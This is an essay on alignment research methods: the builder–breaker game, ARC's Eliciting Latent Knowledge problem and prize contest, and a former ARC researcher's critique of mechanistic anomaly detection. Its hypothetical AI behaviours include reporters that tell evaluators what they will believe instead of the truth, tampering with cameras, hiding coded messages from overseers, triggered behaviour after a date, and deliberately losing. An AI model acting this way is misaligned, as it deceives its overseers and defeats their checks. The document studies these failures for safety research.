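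Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) separates several reasons for assuming the worst that people tend to confuse with each other. One is that something, such as an AI that wants a harmful program to pass review, is searching for your mistakes.

Training a neural network is different because the process isn't aimed at producing a dangerous one. If half of the models it might find are safe, developers have an even chance of getting a safe one, so the risk depends on how common the bad models are. Shlegeris wrote the essay after noticing that he had been confusing these two situations.

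Cryptographers have another reason for designing ciphers as if someone reads every message, although usually nobody does. A cipher that works under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. If no such cipher exists, they learn that they need another way to keep people from reading the messages.

Step 4 of the game is about training, so the first reason doesn't justify it. The breaker wins by describing a bad reporter that training *could* produce, even if it would do so only once in a million attempts. The cryptographer's reason does justify the step, unless the problem has proved impossible under such harsh assumptions. But it is a reason for a researcher to keep looking for a better method. A developer choosing between today's methods needs to know how often each one fails, which a lost round doesn't show.

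### When is a story good enough?

The game depends on which stories count as plausible. Rohin Shah liked the general approach but asked how Christiano could tell that a story was compelling enough that he should go back to looking for a new algorithm. Christiano answered that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which is a low bar.

Shah then showed how low it was with a story that seems to defeat any algorithm. Developers train a model, and it learns a rule of thumb that works in every situation they thought of but fails in one they didn't. One day that situation arises. No algorithm comes with a guarantee that its designers thought of everything, so if this story is allowed, the breaker always wins and nobody learns anything.

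Christiano replied that he starts with stories like that, then asks what the rule of thumb is, what the situation is, and why the combination leads the model to kill people. He keeps adding details until he either finds that the story doesn't make sense or is convinced that someone could fill in the rest. A model may have billions of parameters, so he can't fill in everything and has to make a judgment at some point.

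Shah accepted this but said he didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's judgments, at least not yet. He meant it as a remark about his own abilities, not the method. I find it more damaging than he did, because if only Christiano can tell who has won a round, a critic can't check the result. Several people could judge the same rounds separately, and how often they agreed would show how bad the problem is.

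Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, tried to place the game on a scale with five levels of strictness. At each level, researchers are satisfied with a method when they reach a different point:

1. **Naive:** they can tell a story about how the method works.
2. **Typical case:** they have looked hard for failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. **Worst case:** they have looked hard and can't think of a plausible failure.
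4. **Ordinary paranoia:** they can't think of a failure that is even logically and physically possible.
5. **Security mindset:** they can also write out an argument that the method is safe, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

Kokotajlo put Christiano at the third level and, more tentatively, MIRI at the fifth. But he noticed that the third level depends on what counts as "plausible". If almost any story counts, the level becomes ordinary paranoia, and if only realistic stories count, it looks more like the typical case.

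Christiano didn't think a firm line was necessary. He was happy for the best remaining failure story to become less and less plausible over the years until it was obviously absurd. He saw the fifth level as a later stopping point, and expected experiments to take over from theory at some point along the way. That is a sensible way to run a research program, but it doesn't help two people who disagree today about whether a particular story is absurd.

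### Minds too simple to be real

Many of the failure stories involve a model that simulates physics or deduces conclusions from a list of axioms. Nobody expects a real neural network to be that tidy, and critics doubted that we could learn much from such stories.

Christiano replies that powerful models will probably do *some* things that resemble logical deduction or physical simulation, among much else. He hadn't seen an alignment method that worked because a model was complicated, so he doubted that a method that failed on simple thinking would succeed on messy thinking. A larger, messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable throughout. A builder can still object if the imagined model is too weak to be dangerous. Christiano and colleagues add that messiness may affect when a method fails. In their caricature, a method would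 fail on a tidy model with a billion parameters but wouldn't fail on a realistic model until it had a trillion.

The game works well against methods that are supposed to succeed whatever the model is like. It is less convincing against methods that rely on what networks actually tend to learn. Alex Turner made this complaint in the comments on Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), which extends the game to probabilistic arguments and unclear concepts. Turner thought the game pushed researchers to respond to one speculative danger after another until they were exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

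Turner's example was an AI that first learns by imitation and then receives rewards for approaching diamonds. A breaker can point out that the AI might come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds, since either goal would be consistent with its training. Turner suspected that a network at that stage wouldn't yet have a detailed picture of its own training, so the rewards would strengthen an interest in diamonds first. He wasn't sure, but he thought experiments could narrow the question down, whereas players of the game tended to conclude that basic reinforcement learning was hopeless and move on to something much more complicated.

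Demski answered that the builder is free to make this argument or to run the test. Turner then agreed that he had been criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it, and that it could be productive if the builder argued back. Demski admitted a bias: he tends to discount such experiments because he doubts that results from today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. The rules permit experiments, but a breaker who shares this doubt can dismiss any result as coming from the wrong kind of model.

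### The comparison with cryptography

When asked for a field where this way of working had succeeded, Christiano pointed to early work in modern cryptography. Researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and gradually turned those stories into definitions. One of these is semantic security, which roughly means that an eavesdropper with limited computing power can learn nothing useful about a message from its encrypted form. He conceded that cryptographers usually leave the storytelling stage quickly, and that stories about the world can never become as exact as the examples theorists use, because one can't list everything in the world the way one can list every point and line in a network.

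Wei Dai asked why the comparison with cryptography didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. A security proof shows that nobody can break a system in certain ways if certain assumptions hold, but an attacker may still get in by doing something the proof didn't cover. Cryptography has this problem even with exact definitions, so we should worry more about an alignment method that has only survived a lot of failure stories.

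Christiano said that in his experience theorists find it easy to think of attacks that a proof doesn't cover, and that systems mostly stay vulnerable because people don't care enough about security to act. To check this, he proposed comparing the theoretical model in a paper about SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers, with a modern implementation. He guessed that experts already knew of a serious gap between the two, or that an interested layperson could find one with moderate effort.

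This is a good test of the game because it concerns how reliable breakers are. A method that has survived years of scrutiny deserves some trust if gaps are easy to find, but much less if each one takes an expert months to find. Christiano acknowledged that he might become more pessimistic after studying cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. He also thought the comparison was imperfect, since alignment is more about not creating an adversary in the first place.

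He didn't want anyone to deploy an algorithm just because it had survived the game. Where failure would be catastrophic, he would want proofs of whatever properties people can prove, tests on inputs chosen to make the system fail, and measurements of how the system changes with scale. He would also want developers to make the training process as bad as possible without violating the safety argument's assumptions, then check whether the result was still safe.

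### The game tree as a classroom exercise

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, used a similar game to teach newcomers. His *MATS Models* (2022) describes the "Game Tree of Alignment", an exercise he ran in a training program called MATS. Participants list strategies for aligning AI, the ways each one fails, patches for those failures, the ways the patches fail, and so on. About 15 people did this together in one enormous nested list. Wentworth found it "delightfully chaotic", but many participants complained that it was unmanageable.

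A participant in a later run gives the rules in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. In groups of two or three, one person writes down as many proposals as possible and the others try to break them. The tree is meant to cover many proposals quickly rather than in depth, whereas players of Christiano's game stay with one method until someone wins.

One group's *Alignment Game Tree* includes a proposal to limit an AI's impact by giving it only five minutes and few resources. The breaker replies that the AI could hand the job to another five-minute AI, in an endless chain. The builder suggests either banning successors, which requires a rigorous definition of a successor, or making the AI truly value finishing within five minutes. The breaker answers that defining this may be as hard as aligning the AI in the first place.

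Iterated amplification appears in the same tree. The breaker suggests that an AI's values might drift a little in each round, so that no one ever catches it. The builder hopes, as Christiano did, that corrigibility will last, and the breaker asks how anyone knows it will. Many of the breaker's moves in the document are fair questions like this one, but Christiano's rules require the breaker to go further and describe a world in which the hope is false and something bad happens.

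Wentworth wanted to save people time. He thought most newcomers spent years on dead ends or minor sub-problems, and that a deep enough tree would reveal the difficulties that keep recurring. As evidence, he noted that he, Christiano and another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, had all arrived at ontology identification by different routes. This is the problem of matching the concepts inside an AI to the things people care about. Wentworth said that Christiano reached it within months of adopting the builder–breaker method, after years on approaches that Wentworth considered dead ends.

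In the later run, participants played a second round and looked for failures that recurred across many proposals. Wentworth calls these taut constraints and thinks researchers have to address them directly. But before that round, he had asked everyone to look at published lists of reasons why alignment is hard. A failure that recurs across the tree may therefore be a real bottleneck, or participants may have picked it up from those lists.

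## Eliciting latent knowledge: the game played in public

In their 2021 report on ELK, Christiano, Cotra and Xu played the builder–breaker game with about a dozen of their own proposals. None clearly won, so they offered outsiders money for better ones.

### Two reporters with the same score

Christiano and colleagues set the problem in the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People can't operate the machinery themselves, so an AI does it. The main part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video they rated highest.

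Some actions would produce a good-looking video by interfering with the camera. People can't follow the actions, so they can't tell when this happens. But the predictor must somehow have accounted for the interference, because otherwise it would have predicted the wrong footage. Developers therefore add the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

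The goal is a direct translator, a reporter that finds what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. The predictor might keep track of what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of places like "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The direct translator would find the diamond among those points and name the place. But the result might instead be a human simulator, which uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, then reports that belief.

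Suppose developers train the reporter on 1,000 videos in which anyone can see what happened. The diamond stays put in 900 of them, and a robber takes it in the other 100. Later, a robber puts up a screen showing a picture of the untouched room and steals the diamond behind it.

| | Where the diamond is | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 training videos | In the room | In the room | "In the room" | "In the room" |
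| 100 training videos | Stolen | Stolen | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| New video, with the screen | Stolen | In the room | "Stolen" | "In the room" |

Both reporters match all 1,000 labels, so both have a training loss of zero, and the data give no basis for choosing between them. If people had mislabelled five of the videos, the human simulator would have reproduced the mistakes and still had zero loss, while the direct translator would have disagreed with five labels, so training would have favoured the bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues mostly ignore this problem and assume perfect labels, which makes the builder's job easier.

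### Four attempts at better labels

The example above is the first round of the game. The builder proposes training only on easy questions and hopes the reporter will also answer hard ones honestly. The breaker offers the human simulator as a counterexample. To rule it out, the builder needs training cases in which the observer is wrong and the label is right.

In the second round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer considers flaws 12, 90 and 17, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives the wrong answer, so training penalizes it.

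The breaker responds with a better human simulator, which models an observer careful enough to check all 100 flaws. This simulator catches everything the operator can do, so it scores as well as the direct translator. But a more capable AI might attack the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows, and even the most careful simulated observer would miss that. So the builder has to find a way to expand what people know.

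The next proposal is to have AI assistants speed up science until people understand the world as well as the predictor does. The assistants might be untrustworthy, and schemes for making them trustworthy, such as debate and iterated amplification, have their own problems. Christiano and colleagues assume that all these problems are solved, so that if the proposal still fails, flaws in those schemes can't be the reason.

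The counterexample this time is that gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than any method a person could follow. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which developers used to produce the predictor, and it adjusts a network little by little to reduce its errors. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Under the rules, the builder can use only slightly more resources than developers would have used on an unsafe AI. Once those are used up, the predictor may still know things that people don't, and a reporter can simulate the best-informed people that those resources allow.

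In the fourth round, the builder tries to avoid the work of doing science by using imitative generalization, in which people adopt whichever model of the world helps them predict best. The breaker repeats Christiano's earlier objection to this method. The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, in which case people who adopted it would not know how to label the video.

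Christiano and colleagues didn't think this left them stuck. They imagine aliens handing us the code that simulates our universe. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might find ourselves in the simulation within a few years, and the right match might be obvious once we saw it. But they wanted a procedure for recognizing the right match in any model, and they didn't have one. Without it, people would still face the original problem of extracting answers from an unfamiliar model.

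The rounds made the problem more specific. At first the trouble seemed to be that people label videos wrongly. By the fourth round it was ontology identification, or matching an AI's concepts to human ones, which remained a problem even when nearly everything else went well. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says its authors didn't know whether this made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

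### Penalizing the wrong reporter

If no set of labels separates the two reporters, developers can look at how a reporter works as well as what it answers. They choose the reporter with the lowest value of

training loss + λ × penalty

where λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty matters. With perfect labels, both reporters have a training loss of zero, so the penalty alone decides between them. The builder needs a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator.

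Complexity is a natural thing to penalize, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people think about the world, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. If the simulator takes 10 megabytes to write down and the translator takes one, the penalty favors the translator. But the simulator stays at 10 megabytes however large the predictor becomes, while the dictionary may grow. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the entry for "person" could be enormous, and once the dictionary passes 10 megabytes, the penalty favors the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example isn't very realistic, but find it more plausible that translating the tangled insides of a neural network would be this complicated.

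A penalty on computation time looks better at first, because a human simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the scene to answer even one question, whereas a translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. The breaker points out that looking things up is slow too if the predictor has ten trillion variables and the answer depends on many of them. The human simulator may be fairly quick on the questions used in training.

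The builder could look for training questions that are hard to work out from the video but easy to look up. A question about an encrypted message wouldn't help, because it would defeat both reporters and give neither an advantage. The authors couldn't rule out that someone would find a suitable set of questions, and they said this counterexample left much more hope than any of the earlier ones. Saying which of their own objections was weak was useful because it showed the next builder which one to work on.

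Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains another penalty with a story about a dishonest translator. You hire someone to translate Chinese and begin to suspect they are making up the translations, so you give them a recording in Japanese or Klingon without telling them. An honest translator will be unable to translate it, but a fake one will keep inventing translations. Likewise, a human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it should work with many different predictors, while a direct translator should produce gibberish when attached to the wrong one. Developers could therefore penalize reporters that work with many predictors.

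The breaker answers with a human simulator that has memorized what its own predictor looks like, so that it can output nonsense when paired with any other. This is easy if the predictor has a short description.

Here the breaker risks the fault that Yudkowsky found in amplification, which is relying on properties that may be incompatible. The objection to the complexity penalty requires a huge predictor, while this objection requires one that is simple to describe. Christiano and colleagues think a predictor can be both, and give the example of a physics simulation that applies a few short laws to a vast number of atoms. They later made this kind of consistency part of the rules for outsiders. A new proposal had to work in a world with all the awkward features they had listed so far, or its author had to show that some of those features were impossible or couldn't occur together. The breaker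 therefore has to use one setting for every objection, as Yudkowsky asked of the builder.

### What the breaker has to show

Astral Codex Ten warned that many of these objections would seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre". They often do, but they are not arbitrary, because the breaker has to describe a clear mistake. Christiano and colleagues break this requirement into three conditions:

1. **The model understands the question.** It would be enough if the model could predict what people would say about almost any hypothetical case, because it would then know how they use the words.
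2. **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question should be about something concrete that people easily understand, and the situation should be a typical example, not a borderline one.
3. **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The best evidence is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

These conditions exclude many arguments that nobody could settle. Suppose an AI explains influenza by viruses, while the people questioning it believe in miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks the AI whether there was miasma in the room. The breaker can't use this case, because the people's idea of miasma is too vague for any answer to be plainly wrong.

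The conditions also prevent the builder from avoiding a loss on a technicality, such as by asking what "diamond" really means after a robber has left a fake. Both sides in this game know what counts as a loss, whereas in the argument over amplification, Christiano and Yudkowsky had no agreed way to recognize harmful optimization in a team's work, so neither could win.

### The contest

Early in 2022, ARC invited the public to play as builders. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample so far. Entrants could win without solving ELK if they forced the breaker to add something new to the story, and ARC listed nine features of the world that the breaker was already using.

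Four people received prizes for ideas they had proposed before the contest. Several of the early ideas relied on gathering more evidence, and ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how they could fail. For example, if developers hide some cameras from the AI and show the footage to the people labelling the videos, the reporter can guess what those cameras will see and simulate someone who has watched all of it.

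Another idea was to have a second AI design an experiment that would expose any tampering. But an experiment can itself tamper with the sensors, and so produce alarming results in a safe vault. One could try to allow for this by trusting only short experiments, on the theory that revealing existing tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. ARC replied that if an AI spent 10N + 100 steps on tampering, it might take N steps to reveal it. A quick job of 200 steps would then take only 10 to reveal, but a thorough job of 3,100 steps would take 300, which is longer than the whole quick job, so the worst tampering would look the safest. ARC claimed only that this could happen, and explicitly left the builder to prove that it couldn't.

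ARC received 197 proposals by the February deadline. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. It sorted about 90% of the proposals into families by the counterexample that defeats them. The table shows six of these families.

| Proposal | Counterexample | Best award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, even when the video is the same | The reporter uses the internal state like dice, to pick one of the stories that fit the video | Honourable mention |
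| Penalize reporters that developers could easily turn into a model of human behavior | The reporter is a human simulator in scrambled form, which nobody can adapt to another use | Honourable mention |
| Reward answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state | The reporter hides a code in its answers to questions that people can't check | Prize |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's internal states are similar | The predictor stores sentences, so a tiny change, such as adding "not", reverses the meaning | Prize |
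| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | What people will believe is sometimes clear from fewer parts than what is true | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor adds a completely new way of predicting, and simulating people is the easier way to cover it | Prize |

An example from the original report makes the fifth row easier to follow. A skilled robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft itself is not yet certain. A reporter trained to read as little as possible can stop reading at that point and answer "safe".

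ARC awarded a prize when the breaker needed a further pessimistic assumption to defeat a proposal. Proposals in which the reporter helps a second AI illustrate this. The reporter can hide messages in its choice of words, or in its answers about things people are unsure of. ARC thought that such opportunities almost always exist, so proposals that failed in this way got only an honourable mention. Better entries restricted the wording and checked that the answers were consistent. To defeat those, the breaker had to assume that the reporter could efficiently hide a message inside a complete and consistent false story about the world. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded those entries prizes.

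### What it means that the entries were so alike

ARC had told entrants that there was "a large space of possible training strategies" and that it had explored only a small fraction of it. Afterwards it reported that most submissions explored approaches it had also considered, and that it had underestimated how much they would converge. Of the 29 winning entries it listed by family, 16 were in the family about helping a second AI. ARC had reserved $50,000 for a proposal that was new to it and either seemed promising enough or could be broken only with a new idea, but the largest prize it paid was $20,000.

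One explanation is that ARC had already found most of the ideas that are easy to find. If so, the contest is some evidence that its list of counterexamples was thorough and that a solution would need a different kind of idea.

But the entrants hadn't worked independently. They had read the same report, with its worked examples and its list of features to overcome, and ARC had advised them that better data alone probably wouldn't be enough. People who start from the same material tend to reach similar ideas. Wentworth's students had the same problem when they looked for recurring failures after reading published lists of them. A better test would have given some entrants only the SmartVault problem and the three conditions, without ARC's proposals, to see whether they came up with the same families.

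The contest also wasn't designed to measure how many ideas exist. ARC wanted to help people understand the problem, and it gave prizes for promising ideas it already knew about. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that the contest was mostly a way to find people ARC might hire. Rediscovering ARC's ideas in a few weeks is a good sign in a job candidate, even if it doesn't bring the problem closer to a solution.

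The contest was oddly designed as a way of criticizing the agenda. It tested nearly 200 proposed solutions, and outsiders could win money by defending one. The rules allowed intermediate prizes for new counterexamples, but the main prizes went to builders. The contest offered no comparable prize for showing that the problem was badly posed or that its worst-case standard was a mistake.

### "By end of 2022"

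Christiano and colleagues had written that they were optimistic about making significant progress within a year, either toward a solution or in understanding what makes the problem hard. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within the year that would qualitatively change their picture.

No solution appeared, and by late 2022 ARC had turned to a new plan to explain why a model makes its predictions and then check whether the usual explanation still applies. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identified finding the explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to expect that anyone could do it. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* put it more strongly, saying there was a good chance that no plan could achieve this step.

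It is hard to say whether the forecast came true, because the authors hadn't defined "significant". ARC had a more specific idea of where it might fail, and a sympathetic reader could count that as progress towards understanding why the problem is hard. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* even considered a possible deep reason, that a model might produce the same result in two different ways that no efficient method can tell apart. But this was still a question, and a forecast is difficult to get wrong if either success or instructive failure would satisfy it. Christiano's earlier forecast about demonstrations of amplification was easier to check, because everyone could see that the demonstrations hadn't appeared.

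The clearest result about why ELK is hard came later and from other people. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the first round of the game into mathematics. They represent an AI's beliefs as a model of what causes what. If Y is the thing in question, the answer y is honest when

P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the AI observes)

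for every other possible answer y′, where P is the AI's own probability. In other words, an honest AI gives its best guess.

They then consider an evaluator who rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess, for example an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. If the engineer makes mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, then every AI that performs optimally in training will be dishonest, because it has to copy the mistakes. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on trickier code, the AI may still have learned to predict the engineer instead of the truth. A training method that doesn't distinguish between AIs that perform equally well can therefore produce either an AI that reports the truth or one that predicts the engineer.

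The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. It rules out a guarantee only for methods that judge an AI solely by its behavior. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded from their counterexamples that they probably needed something more, so they turned to penalties on how the reporter works. Such a penalty is a way to prefer one reporter over another that performs equally well, so the theorem leaves that approach open. The theorem also shows only that training can produce the dishonest AI, not how often it would. That is enough under a worst-case standard, but it doesn't refute the hope that ordinary training will probably work.

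Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers model the world using the same variables, so the mismatch from the fourth round never arises. Even in this easier case, feedback on behavior can't guarantee honesty. A method that did guarantee it here would still leave the problem of an AI whose model contains no diamonds.

### What does the predictor "know"?

The third condition for a counterexample depends on a word that Christiano and colleagues never define. They said they didn't expect a formal definition before someone solved the problem, and that human judgment would decide in the meantime.

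They did offer some signs that a predictor knows something. Roughly, something in its computation should be reliably connected to the fact, and that connection should be part of why it predicts well. Suppose the robber's screen will tear a week after the theft. To predict that the camera will then show an empty pedestal, the predictor has to keep track, in some form, of the fact that the diamond is gone, so we can reasonably say it knows this.

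Now suppose the screen never tears and the theft leaves no trace. The predictor can get the video right without working out where the diamond is, so it may not know. It probably still knows there is a screen in front of the camera, since otherwise it couldn't have predicted the picture. The breaker should therefore ask "Is the camera showing the real room?" rather than "Where is the diamond?" The choice of question matters a great deal for thefts nobody can ever detect, which are the most worrying ones.

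*Core assumptions of ELK*, a philosophical critique of these criteria, highlights the assumption that the predictor can be arbitrarily complex or alien. This creates a problem for the breaker, because a stranger predictor makes it easier to argue that the reporter will fail to translate it, but harder to be sure that the predictor has anything we should call knowledge. The later counterexamples rely on very strange predictors, so they are more vulnerable to this objection than the first one.

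*Two challenges for ELK* raises the problem of telling a model's beliefs from the other things it represents. To predict a robbery, a model may need to represent what the robber believes, what the guard believes and what will actually happen. Each of these could include something that looks like "the diamond is in the safe". A reporter that reads the guard's version would translate it accurately and still give the wrong answer. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Abram Demski connects ELK to an older philosophical puzzle about a "radical interpreter", who has all the information needed to work out what a language means but doesn't yet understand it. Philosophers disagree about how much information that is. The SmartVault's developers have much less information than this interpreter, since they can't check where the diamond is.

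"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that none of this matters yet, because every proposal so far fails in cases where nobody seriously doubts that the model knows better. It adds that by the time a proposal fails only in debatable cases, researchers will have made a lot of progress. This is a convincing defense of the breaker's victories, because the breaker needs only one case and can choose a clear one. It is less convincing as a defense of the goal, because a builder who claims to have solved ELK has to cover every case in which the model knows the answer, and without a definition nobody can say which cases those are. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by giving their AI a well-defined set of beliefs from the start, but they acknowledge that real systems may not have beliefs that anyone can read.

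## ARC's search for explanations: a former insider's critique

In the ELK game, a reporter could give all the right answers in training for the wrong reason. Under the plan ARC adopted in late 2022, developers instead work out why the predictor's videos normally show a diamond, then check whether the same explanation holds in a new case.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a robber who swaps the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames of video. The picture normally stays the same from frame to frame because light is bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms, but this time it stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and copied it. A system that detected that the normal explanation no longer applied could raise an alarm, and nobody would have to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. ARC calls this approach mechanistic anomaly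 detection.

ARC later hoped to use the same explanations for low probability estimation, which means calculating the risk of a catastrophe too rare to show up in tests. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of an AI that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests before then might never reveal the change in behavior, even though something in the network must make the AI wait.

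ARC doesn't expect to prove much about a network of realistic size, so it settles for heuristic explanations. It admitted at the outset that it had no adequate definition of a heuristic explanation. It would also have to find these explanations and check whether a particular case is "because of" a given explanation. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the checking within six months.

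### A reason for every coincidence

The plan depends on the no-coincidence principle. In ARC's version, every surprising true mathematical statement has an explanation that, in the right formal language, is not much longer than the statement. The name comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. On its blog, ARC has discussed his paper on why people believe unproved statements.

The usual example is the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n (the natural logarithm of n) is prime, or about one in 14 near a million. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in every (ln n)² numbers, or once in 191 near a million. These chances shrink so slowly that their sum over all n is infinite, so we should expect infinitely many pairs.

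The independence assumption is slightly wrong. If n is odd, then n + 2 is odd too, which makes a pair more likely. Correcting for this and similar effects changes the expected number of pairs but not the conclusion. Mathematicians generally found the argument convincing without a proof.

A neural network is also a mathematical object, so the principle suggests that there is an explanation for any surprising behavior it shows. Training is the search that produces the behavior, and ARC hopes to run a second search alongside it that finds the explanation, using a small fraction of the compute. No human could read the explanation, so a computer would use it directly.

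David Matolcsi worked on this plan at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in it. His three posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), go through the plan's components one by one. ARC supported him and recommended the posts to its readers. He put the chance that the plan's ambitious version would work at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

Matolcsi found even the no-coincidence principle dubious. ARC's researchers had looked at many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a short explanation, but the Hadamard conjecture was an exception. It states that for every width divisible by four, a square grid can be filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple reason for it. ARC is therefore more or less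 committed to thinking that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has noticed.

This is awkward for ARC but doesn't refute the principle, because someone may still find the explanation. ARC also has yet to define a formal language for writing explanations, and until it does, nobody can measure how long one is.

### "Barack", then "Obama"

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. If you type "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model, it continues with "Obama". The full reason involves an American election and everything that led up to it, but within the network the pairing is a brute fact, learned because the two words kept appearing together. Matolcsi calls this an empirical regularity, and any explanation of GPT-2 has to take it as given.

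But if an explanation can take some facts as given, it might also assume that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to. An AI that was only pretending to be nice would fit that explanation. ARC needed a rule that allows the first kind of assumption and forbids the second, but it didn't have one. Matolcsi didn't show that such a rule is impossible.

ARC hoped to avoid drawing a sharp line. It would score explanations by how well they covered the important parts of the model's behavior, and let the search use a fixed computing budget to improve the score. Matolcsi calls the resulting problem capacity allocation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. An explanation that derives both from gravity seems better than one that lists them separately. But if the score rewards this, the search may spend its budget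 rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned. There is no limit to such discoveries, so the budget could run out before the search finds a deception. Yet the search does need to find some derivations, such as that "behaves nicely in tests" follows from "wants power" and "knows that pretending will help".

One commenter argued that training already solves a problem like this. A network learns to memorize Obama's surname and to compress the facts about falling fruit into a general rule without being told to do either, because developers train it to reduce error. A well-chosen score for explanations might work the same way. A skeptic answered that training only has to capture what helps the model perform, while the search for explanations must also uncover a hidden motive that may not affect performance and ignore the many other details that don't affect it either. The analogy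 shows that some version of the allocation problem is solvable, but it doesn't show that this one is. Matolcsi doubted that the right score was even possible, though his argument establishes only that nobody knew how to define it.

### As much as the model knows

An AI's success may also depend on things outside it, such as a Python interpreter that runs its code. ARC concluded that an explanation needs to know only as much about these things as the model knows. But ARC also wanted to explain the model's actual success, and Matolcsi never understood how to combine the two. Suppose an AI gets 90% of its problems right and misses the rest because the interpreter has a bug the AI doesn't know about. Explaining the 90% requires mentioning the bug, which an explanation limited to the model's knowledge can't do. "As much as the model knows" remains undefined until someone specifies which kind of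 explanation ARC wants.

Other explanations have to mention goals. We expect to find food on a shop's shelves because the staff are competent and it is their job to put it there, even if we don't know which lorry brought it. Matolcsi calls these explanations teleological, and he saw no other concise way to explain events in a world full of people and AIs. But "the cameras will show a diamond because a competent AI wants them to" applies equally well to an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras. An explanation must therefore include some teleological reasoning but not too much, and ARC also lacked a definition of how much is too much.

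Matolcsi noticed that his colleagues often postponed the hardest questions until someone had solved the problem of empirical regularities, on which they had made no progress. Each postponement was reasonable, since researchers can't do everything at once, but together they made much of the plan depend on one sub-problem. A critic who asked about interpreters or shopkeepers would be told to wait for the same answer, and if there is no answer, all these components fail together.

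### The usual reason

In his second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi asks what counts as an anomaly. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the training examples, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond stays put, but is that for the usual reason? A detector that raises an alarm here may raise one whenever something new happens, but a detector that doesn't may also miss a new way of tampering with the cameras.

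Others at ARC agreed that false alarms would occur but expected them only in outlandish cases, while Matolcsi thought a new type of drill might be enough to cause one. He then doubted that they really disagreed, since there was no algorithm to disagree about.

To avoid the question, ARC often studied an easier case called safe distillation. Developers have a slow model T that they trust and a fast model U that they have trained to do the same tasks. They want to catch any answer from U that T wouldn't have given, without running T. This gives a clear definition of an anomaly. The task may also be feasible, because U has already learned to do what T does, and developers might match the parts of U to the parts of T.

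In Matolcsi's chess counterexample, T is the minimax algorithm, which works through every possible continuation of the game and so takes impossibly long to run, and U is a strong chess network. They often choose the same move. He could not imagine how anyone would match the network's activations to steps of minimax, or use such a match to tell when the network was losing on purpose. This is a strong reason to doubt the matching idea in the worst case, but it doesn't prove that nothing else could work.

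He was almost as pessimistic about realistic models. If T and U can search the web, the reason they usually agree depends partly on what is on the web, which is an empirical regularity. ARC had assumed a trusted slow model partly to avoid dealing with such regularities, but it would have to deal with them to use the model.

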